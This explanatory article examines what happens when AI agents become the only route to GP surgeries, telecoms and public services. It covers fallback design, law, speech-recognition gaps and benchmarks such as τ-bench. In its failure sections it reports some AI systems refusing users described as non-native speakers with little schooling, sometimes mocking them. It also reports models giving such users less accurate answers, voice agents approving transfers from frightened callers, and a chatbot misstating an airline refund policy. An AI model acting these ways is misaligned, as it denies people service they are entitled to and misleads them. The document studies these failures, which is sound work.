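# Human Fallback Paths When AI Agents Become the Only Way to Reach a Service

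## What a human fallback path is

A human fallback path is a way to reach a person who can resolve a problem when an automated service fails to. It may be a receptionist who takes over a phone call, or a counter where a customer can explain the problem face to face. These paths matter more as companies and public bodies replace phone menus, forms and front-desk staff with AI agents. These agents are conversational systems that answer requests by text or voice and can act on them, for example by changing a booking. Many people get faster service this way, but those the agent cannot help need another way to get help.

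In *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster describes a call made by a patient in South Yorkshire, England. She needed to see a doctor the same day, but her surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away, so she rang. An AI agent answered, could not understand her and kept repeating itself. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears. The only advice she got was to go to a hospital emergency department, and she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that the figures surgeries receive would show her call as answered.

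### How an AI agent works

Emma, an agent that several surgeries in the region have used, picks up at once because software can take every call at the same time. It asks why the caller is ringing and accepts an answer in ordinary words. It works out what the caller needs, asks some questions (usually including name, date of birth and address), and sends the answers to the surgery as a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next, and a GP, or family doctor, makes any clinical decision.

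Other agents finish the job themselves. At Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company, they check and restart customers' routers and explain high bills, its chief AI officer, Kartik Sheth, said in a conference interview (Dina, 2026, *'It's goosebumps'*). When a caller's broadband keeps dropping, the agent's language model has to interpret the complaint, consult the customer's account and the company's rules for that kind of fault, and then trigger a tool, a piece of conventional software that sends the restart command.

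Phone menus and older chatbots work differently from AI agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a customer-service bill, *AB 1609* (2026), sorts chatbots by how they produce replies. Menu-based bots lead users through a fixed tree of buttons. Rule-based bots look for keywords in the user's message and return an answer from a prepared database. AI-driven bots generate a reply to whatever the user wrote, and can ask a clarifying question first.

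A menu offers only the options its designers put into it, so a caller whose problem isn't listed finds out fairly quickly. An agent replies to any sentence, which makes it much easier to use when it can handle the request, but callers have a harder time telling when it can't help them. The California committee calls the resulting loop by its popular name, "chatbot purgatory".

People already use these systems for more than getting information. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 58% of those who use generative AI for customer service had used it to complete a task on their behalf. Among business customers, the figure was 74%.

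### When the agent becomes the only route

An agent is optional when people can easily avoid it because the counter is open and somebody answers the phone. It is the default when people are sent to it first but can still reach a human. It is a mandatory interface when people must use it to get the service, either because a rule requires it or because every other route has closed or become impractical.

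Some organisations close the other routes as a matter of policy. On the feedback site Care Opinion, a patient of Dam Head Medical Centre described a message announcing that the practice had ended telephone booking and would take appointment requests only online. A service can also end up with a single route without anyone planning it. A surgery described by Healthwatch Doncaster brought in the phone agent Emma because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Patients who could not use Emma started coming to the building before the doors opened at eight, and they took the same-day appointments while others were still answering Emma's questions on the phone. The people on the phone called this queue jumping, and aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. To make things fair, the surgery stopped same-day bookings in person, which removed the one route that had been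 working for people who could not manage the phone. The surgery has since switched Emma off.

In commercial services the change tends to be slower. The phone number disappears from the website, or the company closes its call centre. Shell, a researcher interviewed by AARP, the American organisation for older people, says companies are inconsistent about whether they still run call centres, and that customers who find a number may face a long wait. Staffed hours also shrink. ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot?* advises readers to call on weekdays, because support on nights and weekends often comes only from bots. Such a company can truthfully say that it has a staffed phone line, but someone who works on weekdays and cannot wait an hour on hold still has to use the agent.

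One customer can face several of these barriers at once. PhoneArena retells a 2026 Reddit post by a Verizon customer whose phone the company had disconnected over a balance that turned out to be a mistake. Verizon would not let the customer discuss the account by phone while the balance was overdue, and the only official alternative was online chat, which the customer could not use without internet access. The customer finally reached a person by pretending to have a technical fault, and that person quickly confirmed the error. This is one anonymous account, but each rule it describes is fairly ordinary, and the customer was locked out because the rules applied together.

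Whether having only one route does harm also depends on the kind of failure. If an agent mishears callers at random, ringing again will usually work. A persistent failure recurs each time the same person tries, because the system is mismatched with that person or their case. One South Yorkshire patient, for example, could not get her answers understood across four separate calls. Ringing again does not help her, and she has no alternative while the agent is the only route.

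### The four parts of a fallback path

A working human fallback path needs a way to leave the AI agent, a queue that moves, a person with authority to decide, and a record that stays with the case. Organisations often provide the way out but neglect the rest.

The exit is the button, key, phrase or other means by which a user leaves the agent and asks for a person. QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma, says callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. But suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can set how many requests a caller must make before being transferred. Some clinicians think one request should be enough. Surgeries can also choose phrases that transfer a caller immediately, and can keep a list of phone numbers that bypass the agent. Practice managers called the list one of the most valuable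 things they have, yet almost no patient knows it exists. At some surgeries, patients can join it only by email or online form.

A human fallback path needs enough staff to keep its queue moving. *Dear AI EMMA*, by the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, describes what happened at Gordon House, a surgery in west London whose receptionists had been taking 350 to 400 calls a day. The AI agent, Emma, ended the morning rush, when 25 people would ring at exactly eight. Then frustrated patients learned how to force a transfer to a receptionist, and the queues built up again. The transfer worked, but the surgery had lost five of the last six receptionists it recruited and didn't have enough staff to take the calls. It gave the supplier two months' notice.

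No organisation can remove the queue entirely. Opus Research's *GenAI Cure for the Common CX Doom Loop* (2024) describes immediate access to staff on every call as mathematically impossible for a company with millions of customers and thousands of human agents. But an organisation can keep the wait short and predictable enough that people stay until they reach a person.

The person at the end of a fallback path needs the power to change something. Christopher Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, asks for "a real person with the authority to make a decision". One of his readers tried to correct a doctor's appointment, but the staff member she reached only repeated a set phrase, and she took the wrong date. The authority needed depends on the matter. A receptionist can move an appointment but cannot decide whether a symptom is urgent.

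Finally, a fallback path needs a record of the case. A handoff is the transfer of a case, with its history, from the agent to a person, and without the history the caller has to start again. Another of Elliott's readers complained that he had to repeat his name, address and member number, even though the log showed that he had called earlier that day and that staff had already verified everything. Worse, a bad record can leave a request unmet, because staff have no reason to open a file that shows the request as finished. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) includes a patient's account of a system that automatically closed requests as "actioned", and the case of someone who asked for a different medicine because of side effects and received the same one again.

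### Three different demands

People who ask for "a human" may want to reach a person, have a person review a decision, or use an offline channel. An organisation can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

Reaching a person means being able to talk or write to one. Human review means that a person reconsiders a decision that a machine made or helped to make. A service can offer one without the other. At the surgeries that use Emma, a member of staff read every request, but some patients still could not get anyone to talk to. Similarly, California bars health plans from denying care solely on the basis of an algorithm, so a licensed professional must make the decision, but that professional need not speak to the patient. Conversely, a call-centre adviser may be easy to reach but have no power to reopen a decision.

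An offline channel is a route that needs neither the internet nor an AI agent, such as a counter, a letter or a staffed phone line. Some people need one however good the agent becomes. If a phone agent handles calls by texting a link, a caller without a smartphone or home internet cannot open it. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that a caller who explains this at the start is not automatically put through to a person. Surgeries can set the system up to do that, but most had never checked what happens to these callers.

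The distinction matters in practice because a right to one of these rarely includes the others. Elliott criticizes recent American laws on human review for covering only decisions labelled significant or consequential, such as those on credit, housing or health care. These laws do not cover someone arguing with a payment company over a stolen balance.

### From the operator key to the Blueprint

People wanted a way out of automated systems before AI agents existed. On automated phone menus, callers learned to press zero for an operator, and many pressed it before hearing the options. The same problem arose with online government services. In 2012 the British government adopted a policy called "digital by default". It aimed to make online services so convenient that everyone able to use them would prefer them, and it promised not to exclude people who could not use them.

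The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022) set out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The fifth, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", says people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on reasonable expectations, broad accessibility and protection from especially harmful effects. People should also have timely access to a person when a system fails or makes an error, and be able to appeal against its effects on them. Organisations should maintain the fallback, train the people who operate it, and publish assessments of how quickly and how well it works, though later discussions often skip these duties.

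None of this was enforceable. Under its disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding, does not state US government policy and creates no legal rights. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website the same day, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. The same article credits the Blueprint with a profound influence on state and local AI laws. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* judged the Blueprint "likely no longer operative". The text is still available on an archived White House page, *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, marked "frozen in time".

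A narrower federal plan also failed. In August 2024 the White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024), announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin work on a rule letting customers of the companies it regulates reach a person by pressing a single button. Forrester's *US Government Tackles “Doom Loops” (But Risks Customer Service Chaos)* objected that callers who skip the menu land in a general queue and may have to be transferred again, and that the extra calls would lengthen the wait for everybody. Gordon House's experience supports the second point. Elliott reports that the Bureau never proposed the rule. California, however, has since passed its own right to a human agent, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

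### How far agent-first service has gone

Estimates of overall adoption are loose. The California committee cites a figure of 80% of companies using or planning to use customer-service chatbots as of 2025, but it comes from a chatbot vendor and counts plans as well as working systems. Individual deployments are more informative. In September 2026 Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, was trialling a voice agent on calls about routine broadband faults. Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* reports that customers who need more help can still speak to the support team, so the agent is a default. In November 2026 the British firm Wavenet launched another AI receptionist for GP surgeries. Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* says it works through triage questions and passes the answers to staff for review. Public bodies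 use agents too, including the US Social Security Administration, which has put one on its national phone line.

Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most, and in some of the ten European countries where it operates, callers no longer reach the old phone menu. Sheth supports the change because, he says, an agent answers around the clock, in 40 to 60 languages, with no time on hold. He said in September 2026 that the share of customer interactions that never reach a human was growing by one or two percentage points a month, which would be 12 to 24 points over a year. This share, the containment rate, counts every contact that ends without a handoff, whether or not the agent solved the problem. A call like that of the South Yorkshire patient who hung up in tears would therefore raise it. Dina's report of the interview does not give the resolution rate, which is the share of contacts in which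 the person's problem was solved.

Sheth also said that when the company switches on an agent for a new kind of call, the agent handles at most 20% of those calls at first and reaches 40% within a couple of months. Getting from 40% to 60% is harder, and going above 80% is harder still, because the remaining calls combine several problems and need an experienced person.

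## What is lost when menus, forms and staff disappear

An AI agent can carry information between a person and an organisation, often faster than menus, forms and staff can. But menus, forms and staff also serve several other functions, which an organisation can lose without noticing.

### Menus and forms

A menu shows people which options exist. Suppose a woman rings her electricity company about a late bill and the phone menu mentions, before the billing option, a priority register for households with medical equipment. She has a dialysis machine at home but had never heard of the register, so she could not have asked for it. An agent that starts by asking how it can help will probably sort out the bill and end the call. Its designers can instruct it to mention the register, but she still cannot check what else it might have offered, because a conversation does not give her a full list of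 options.

A form shows which facts count. A claimant who sees a box for childcare costs learns that those costs matter. Everyone gets the same boxes in the same order, so two people in the same position will usually give the same facts. In a conversation, the questions depend on what the person says first. Of two people in the same position, one who knows the official name and says "I want to claim housing benefit" starts a claim, while one who says "I can't pay my rent" may get advice on budgeting instead.

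*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can still include irrelevant questions or reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job. Only the person on the call hears an irrelevant question, whereas anyone can see one on a printed form and complain.

A form stays the same, so people can learn it and help others fill it in. An advice worker who has filled in the same form two hundred times knows which question trips people up and which document the office always wants. A daughter can sit down with her father and go through it page by page. Neither can prepare someone in the same way for a conversation that goes differently for each caller and may change when the organisation updates the agent.

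A completed form leaves a dated copy, which settles most arguments about what the person filed and when. People can save a text chat if they think to do so before the window closes. After a phone call, most people have only their memory and an entry in their call log.

### Staff

A good receptionist notices things nobody has asked her to look for, such as when a patient rings about a repeat prescription and is struggling for breath. She can also use discretion, for example by accepting a late form from someone whose husband has just died. If there is a dispute later, the person she dealt with can name her, and somebody can ask her what she said.

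Voice agents have trouble noticing when a caller is frightened. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a common design in which speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech system reads it aloud. The language model works from a transcript, and a frightened person's transcript can look much like a calm person's.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four leading voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on conversations in which tone mattered as well as words, and all four acted on the words. According to the summary quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, the systems ended calls with people who were crying but insisted they were fine, approved bank transfers for callers who sounded afraid, and signed up callers who had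 agreed sarcastically. A bank clerk who hears fear in a customer's voice can stop the transfer and ask about it, though a clerk might well have missed some of these cues too, and the summary gives no comparison with human staff.

### A benefit claim with a deadline

The losses add up when there is a deadline. Suppose a city pays a housing benefit only to people who claim it within 30 days of losing a job, and Rosa, a cleaner, lost hers 26 days ago.

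If Rosa claims by form, the deadline is at the top of the first page. One box asks for the date her job ended. Another asks for the names of everyone in her household, so she lists her mother, whom she would not have thought to mention, and this raises the payment. A neighbour who claimed last year tells her to attach her final payslip. She hands the form in at the counter, where the clerk stamps it and gives her a copy. If the office then loses the form, she can prove what she filed and that she filed it on time.

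If Rosa claims through an agent, she can ring at nine in the evening, in Spanish, without finding out which form she needs. She says she has lost her job and can't pay the rent. The agent asks about her income and address, tells her help is available and says the office will be in touch. Rosa believes she has made a claim, but the system has logged only an enquiry about rent. She never mentioned her mother, because nothing prompted her to. Her neighbour's advice was little help because he had opened his own call differently and got different questions. On day 41 she rings again and learns that the office has no claim from her. Her call log proves that she rang on day 26 and for how long, but the office holds any recording of the call.

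A better agent would avoid most of this. It could ask every question on the form, state plainly whether a claim now exists, and send Rosa a dated copy of her answers. The city could also keep the form alongside the agent, though the form could fail her too, since she might never have heard of it or might have given up on page four. Rosa was hurt because she could not see the list of questions and got no receipt, and a city can fix both problems while keeping the agent.

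### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a wrong answer from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the website's bereavement travel page, but the policy on that page did not allow claims after travel.

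Moffatt also rang the airline that day, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that this employee mentioned the rule about claiming afterwards, so the employee does not appear to have corrected the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for C$794.98 and then a return for C$845.38, applied for the refund on 17 November, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent in a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

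Before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. It pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. It also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the page over the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation,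 because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages look C$10 too low, because the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36 but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36. Anyone can find this error because the sums are in writing.

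The case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, and how much depends on proof. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat but only a recollection of the C$380 quote from the phone call. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that recollection because the airline, which was in the best position to know the fare, offered no other figure, though a better-prepared company would have.

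Lawyers should not rely too heavily on the ruling. A few days after it, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to an academic mailing list. The remedy was also money, and it came 15 months after the flight. That suits an overpriced ticket, but Rosa would need the office to accept her late claim in time for her to pay the rent.

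### The case for agents

Menus, forms and staff do these things well only for some people. To learn from a form which facts count, people must be able to read the language it is printed in. Counters tend to be open when most people are at work. Agents such as Deutsche Telekom's can answer at any hour and in dozens of languages. An agent can also explain an unfamiliar word, skip questions that don't apply, and fill in the form while someone describes the problem in their own words.

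The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing AI customer support as having "no phone tree" and "no transfers". He also said that it does not make mistakes, which goes too far, but half of customers in Gartner's survey of early 2026 said that dealing with companies was easier when the companies used generative AI.

Staff are also less consistent than an account of a good receptionist suggests. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of job interviews by Jabarian and Henkel, who worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. About 60% got an interview with an AI voice agent, 20% got a human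 recruiter, and 20% could choose. The agent disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI, and it used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which had up to 14 topics, including the applicant's location, working hours and experience. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% expected Anna's interviews to be of lower quality. But 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. More applicants in the AI group also started the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and were still in it a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). These gaps are about one percentage point or less, but they mean 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people who stayed for a month. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised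 version of the paper, adds that people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

The transcripts suggest why. Half of Anna's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Part of that gap reflects discretion, since recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant clearly didn't qualify, for instance because they lived too far away. But discretion can also allow discrimination. In Jabarian and Henkel's follow-up survey, 5.98% of applicants who had spoken to a recruiter reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those who had spoken to Anna. This comparison rests on small numbers, and only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, although they found Anna less natural.

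These results suggest that a conversation can preserve what a form provides. Anna went through a fixed list with everyone, much as a form does, and did it more thoroughly than human interviewers. But a job interview is an easier case than a call for help, because the interviewer already knows which facts matter and the applicant only has to answer. The woman with the dialysis machine doesn't know that the machine is relevant, so she depends on the electricity company having set up the agent to ask about it.

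In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and in 7% the agent broke down. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the agent cut the median wait for an interview from about 12 hours to under 8. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide on those applicants, compared with 2.6 days after interviews they had done themselves. The delay had moved from the interview to the recruiter's decision, and the whole process ended up slightly longer. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, and he and Henkel report that the firm had no role in the analysis.

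### What people choose and what they tell surveys

Of the applicants who could choose and did, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site, where a recruiter offered them the choice.

Customer surveys suggest nearly the opposite. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, 64% preferred that companies not use AI in customer service (Gartner, 2024). In Gartner's 2026 survey, 87% said that being able to reach a human is essential when a company uses generative AI. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices (The Independent, *Hate talking to AI customer support*, 2026).

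Some of the most quoted figures on how many customers prefer a real person come from companies whose results suit their products. AnswerConnect, which sells call answering by real people, reports in *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* that 85% of 6,000 people prefer a real person. Verint, which sells customer-service software, found a lower figure, 61%. It also found that 69% of those people would switch to automated self-service if it fully resolved their problem, according to Ballard in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*.

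Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) is more useful because it comes from a consumer organisation, has a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults, and covers experience as well as preference. Among people who had dealt with a financial company's customer-service chatbot, 36% felt positive about it and 42% felt negative. For AI fraud alerts, 70% felt positive. The chatbot results don't support the California Senate Judiciary Committee's remark that "everybody hates" chatbots, but they don't show broad approval either.

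The applicants' choices and the survey answers conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different things. People can want a human to be available and still not want to deal with one today. The applicants who picked Anna knew that a human would make the decision, so they kept the human involvement that many survey respondents are afraid of losing.

Choosing a human also meant a longer wait, which survey questions about preferring humans seldom mention. Anna was available at once, while a recruiter required an appointment. The preference for humans weakens when a survey question includes a wait. In a company's survey of 594 consumers, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or longer.

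The applicants were also mostly in their twenties, and nothing had gone wrong for them yet. People usually contact customer service because something has gone wrong, and many remember the last time they did. Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Yet for their latest service problem, the same group of customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. They seem to distrust company chatbots more than AI. The experiment's 78% may also be a little high, because applicants who did not choose in time got a call from Anna, which explained how it worked before asking them to decide.

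Choosing between an AI and a person can itself put people at a disadvantage. Applicants who picked the AI interviewer had somewhat lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up work in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what happens when employers treat the choice as a sign of ability. In their model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. A bank or benefits office that records who asks for a person could also draw conclusions from that choice.

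## How agents fail people, and which people

To handle a booking change, an AI agent has to turn the caller's speech into text, work out what the caller wants, confirm who is calling, apply the organisation's rules, use the right software tool and correctly report what it did. A mistake at any stage can make the whole call fail, and different people get stuck at different stages.

### Hearing the caller

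Engineers measure speech recognition by word error rate. They count the words a system got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person spoke. A rate of 5% means about one mistake for every twenty words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words that nobody spoke.

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used speech recognisers and found an average English error rate of 19.9% on conversation, compared with 4.1% on read speech. Error rates on very short utterances were higher still, between 39% and 74% depending on the system. This matters on service calls, where many answers are only a word or two long and one mistake can reverse the meaning, as when "no I can" becomes "no I can't". Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate on samples from the same collection, so most of the speech was clear enough to understand.

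The best-known study of who gets misheard is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists other studies that found gaps by age, gender, region and first language.

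Tay and colleagues give more recent figures for three groups. The ranges below run from the best of the seven systems to the worst, and the Chinese figures are based on characters instead of words.

| Speakers | English error rate | Chinese error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with non-native (English) or regional (Chinese) accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |

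In English, then, an accent alone no longer causes many errors on clear recordings. The English result for older adults comes from people aged 50 and over and clips lasting only a few seconds, so it is weak evidence of how well the systems would understand an 85-year-old with a hoarse voice explaining a complicated bill. In Chinese, accuracy on regional accents depends heavily on the system. Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 7.5% of characters wrong, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 62.5% wrong, although Gemini was the better of the two on accented English.

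Impaired speech causes much more trouble. Dysarthria is a group of disorders in which damage to the nerves or muscles used for speaking makes speech slurred, slow or uneven. It affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026). *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which speech recognition error rates often exceeded 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and 60% for people with severe dysarthria. The best current systems may do better than those studies found, but they would have to do much better before someone with severe dysarthria could use a phone agent.

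Speech recognisers clearly work worse for people who stutter, but how much worse is unclear. *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) reports that large recognisers still have high error rates on stuttered speech because they were trained on fluent speech and rely on one sound leading smoothly to the next. OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, gets only 56% of disfluent words right, according to research cited in *Beyond WER* (2026). Some of those words are "um", which an agent can safely miss. A silent block may do more harm, because software can mistake it for the end of the caller's turn and cut the person off.

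Cognitive impairment seems to make a smaller difference. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* cites a study in which error rates were high for both groups: 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, and 15% to 34% for cognitively healthy people of similar age.

### Understanding the request

Even a perfect transcript can leave out the fact that matters. The most careful evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios each, such as a student getting a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered. Three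 doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

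Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out something important. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the picture. Users added more symptoms later in just seven of those 16. When a model did mention the right condition, many users failed to pick it out from the wrong ones it had also suggested. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

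The participants were role-playing, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but it is much less clear that they are better at drawing out missing facts. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on a set of cases that included some where the right response was to ask the patient for more information. Even with prompting, the models recognised only 33.5% of those cases on average, but they recognised 75.8% of the cases that needed urgent care.

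Other results are mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. But exam-style tests can understate models' ability. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models scored 63.6% in an exam format and 70.1% on messages worded as a patient might write them, though no human users took part.

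The same difficulty arises outside medicine, as in the example of the electricity customer who had no reason to mention her dialysis machine.

### Weaker English and less schooling

A model may also give a worse answer to a question it has understood, because of who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native speaker of English, and accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. On 1,000 science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

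Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described the user as a non-native speaker with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some of the refusals mocked the user's supposed way of speaking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. Real customers also rarely tell a customer-service agent about their education.

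But their writing can give a similar impression. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used 174,000 real requests for writing help to produce 190,911 versions that differed in fluency, then collected answers from 34 open-weight (downloadable) models. The least fluent requests got lower-quality answers. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and organisation but did not copy spelling mistakes, so a spellchecker would not close the gap.

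These two studies can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap, because they used different models and tasks, and neither covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. Writing help also differs from customer service, where someone cancelling a contract may not care how polished the reply is. The risk for that person is that the agent gives wrong information or refuses to help, and only the older study measured those failures.

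### How researchers test service tasks

Much of the evidence for the remaining stages comes from a family of tests that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at Sierra, an American company that sells customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights.

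In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process only the return. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave her both figures. The result is pass or fail, and the tone of the conversation doesn't affect it.

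Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time sounds dependable, but its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs, and average the result over all tasks:

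pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The gap means that GPT-4o passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others again and again. A customer with a hard request could therefore keep trying without success, even though the agent handled easy requests reliably.

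Scores have risen a lot since then. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the original airline tasks. On the airline tasks of the successor test, τ²-bench, the leaderboard *tau2 bench airline* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 79.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. Ling 3.1 Flash scores 79.3% at about 3 cents a task, compared with 92 cents for Fable 5.

Because such different models all score just below 80%, some of their failures may be due to flaws in the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, for reasons such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. *J-tau* (2026) reports that invalid tasks remain even after revisions, and that the way researchers combine the scores makes some models look better than they are.

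The simulated customers are a bigger weakness. When Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with language models playing the patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated results also did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A working service may therefore fail more people than a benchmark suggests, though it may also fail fewer, since a company can tune an agent to its own rules and customers.

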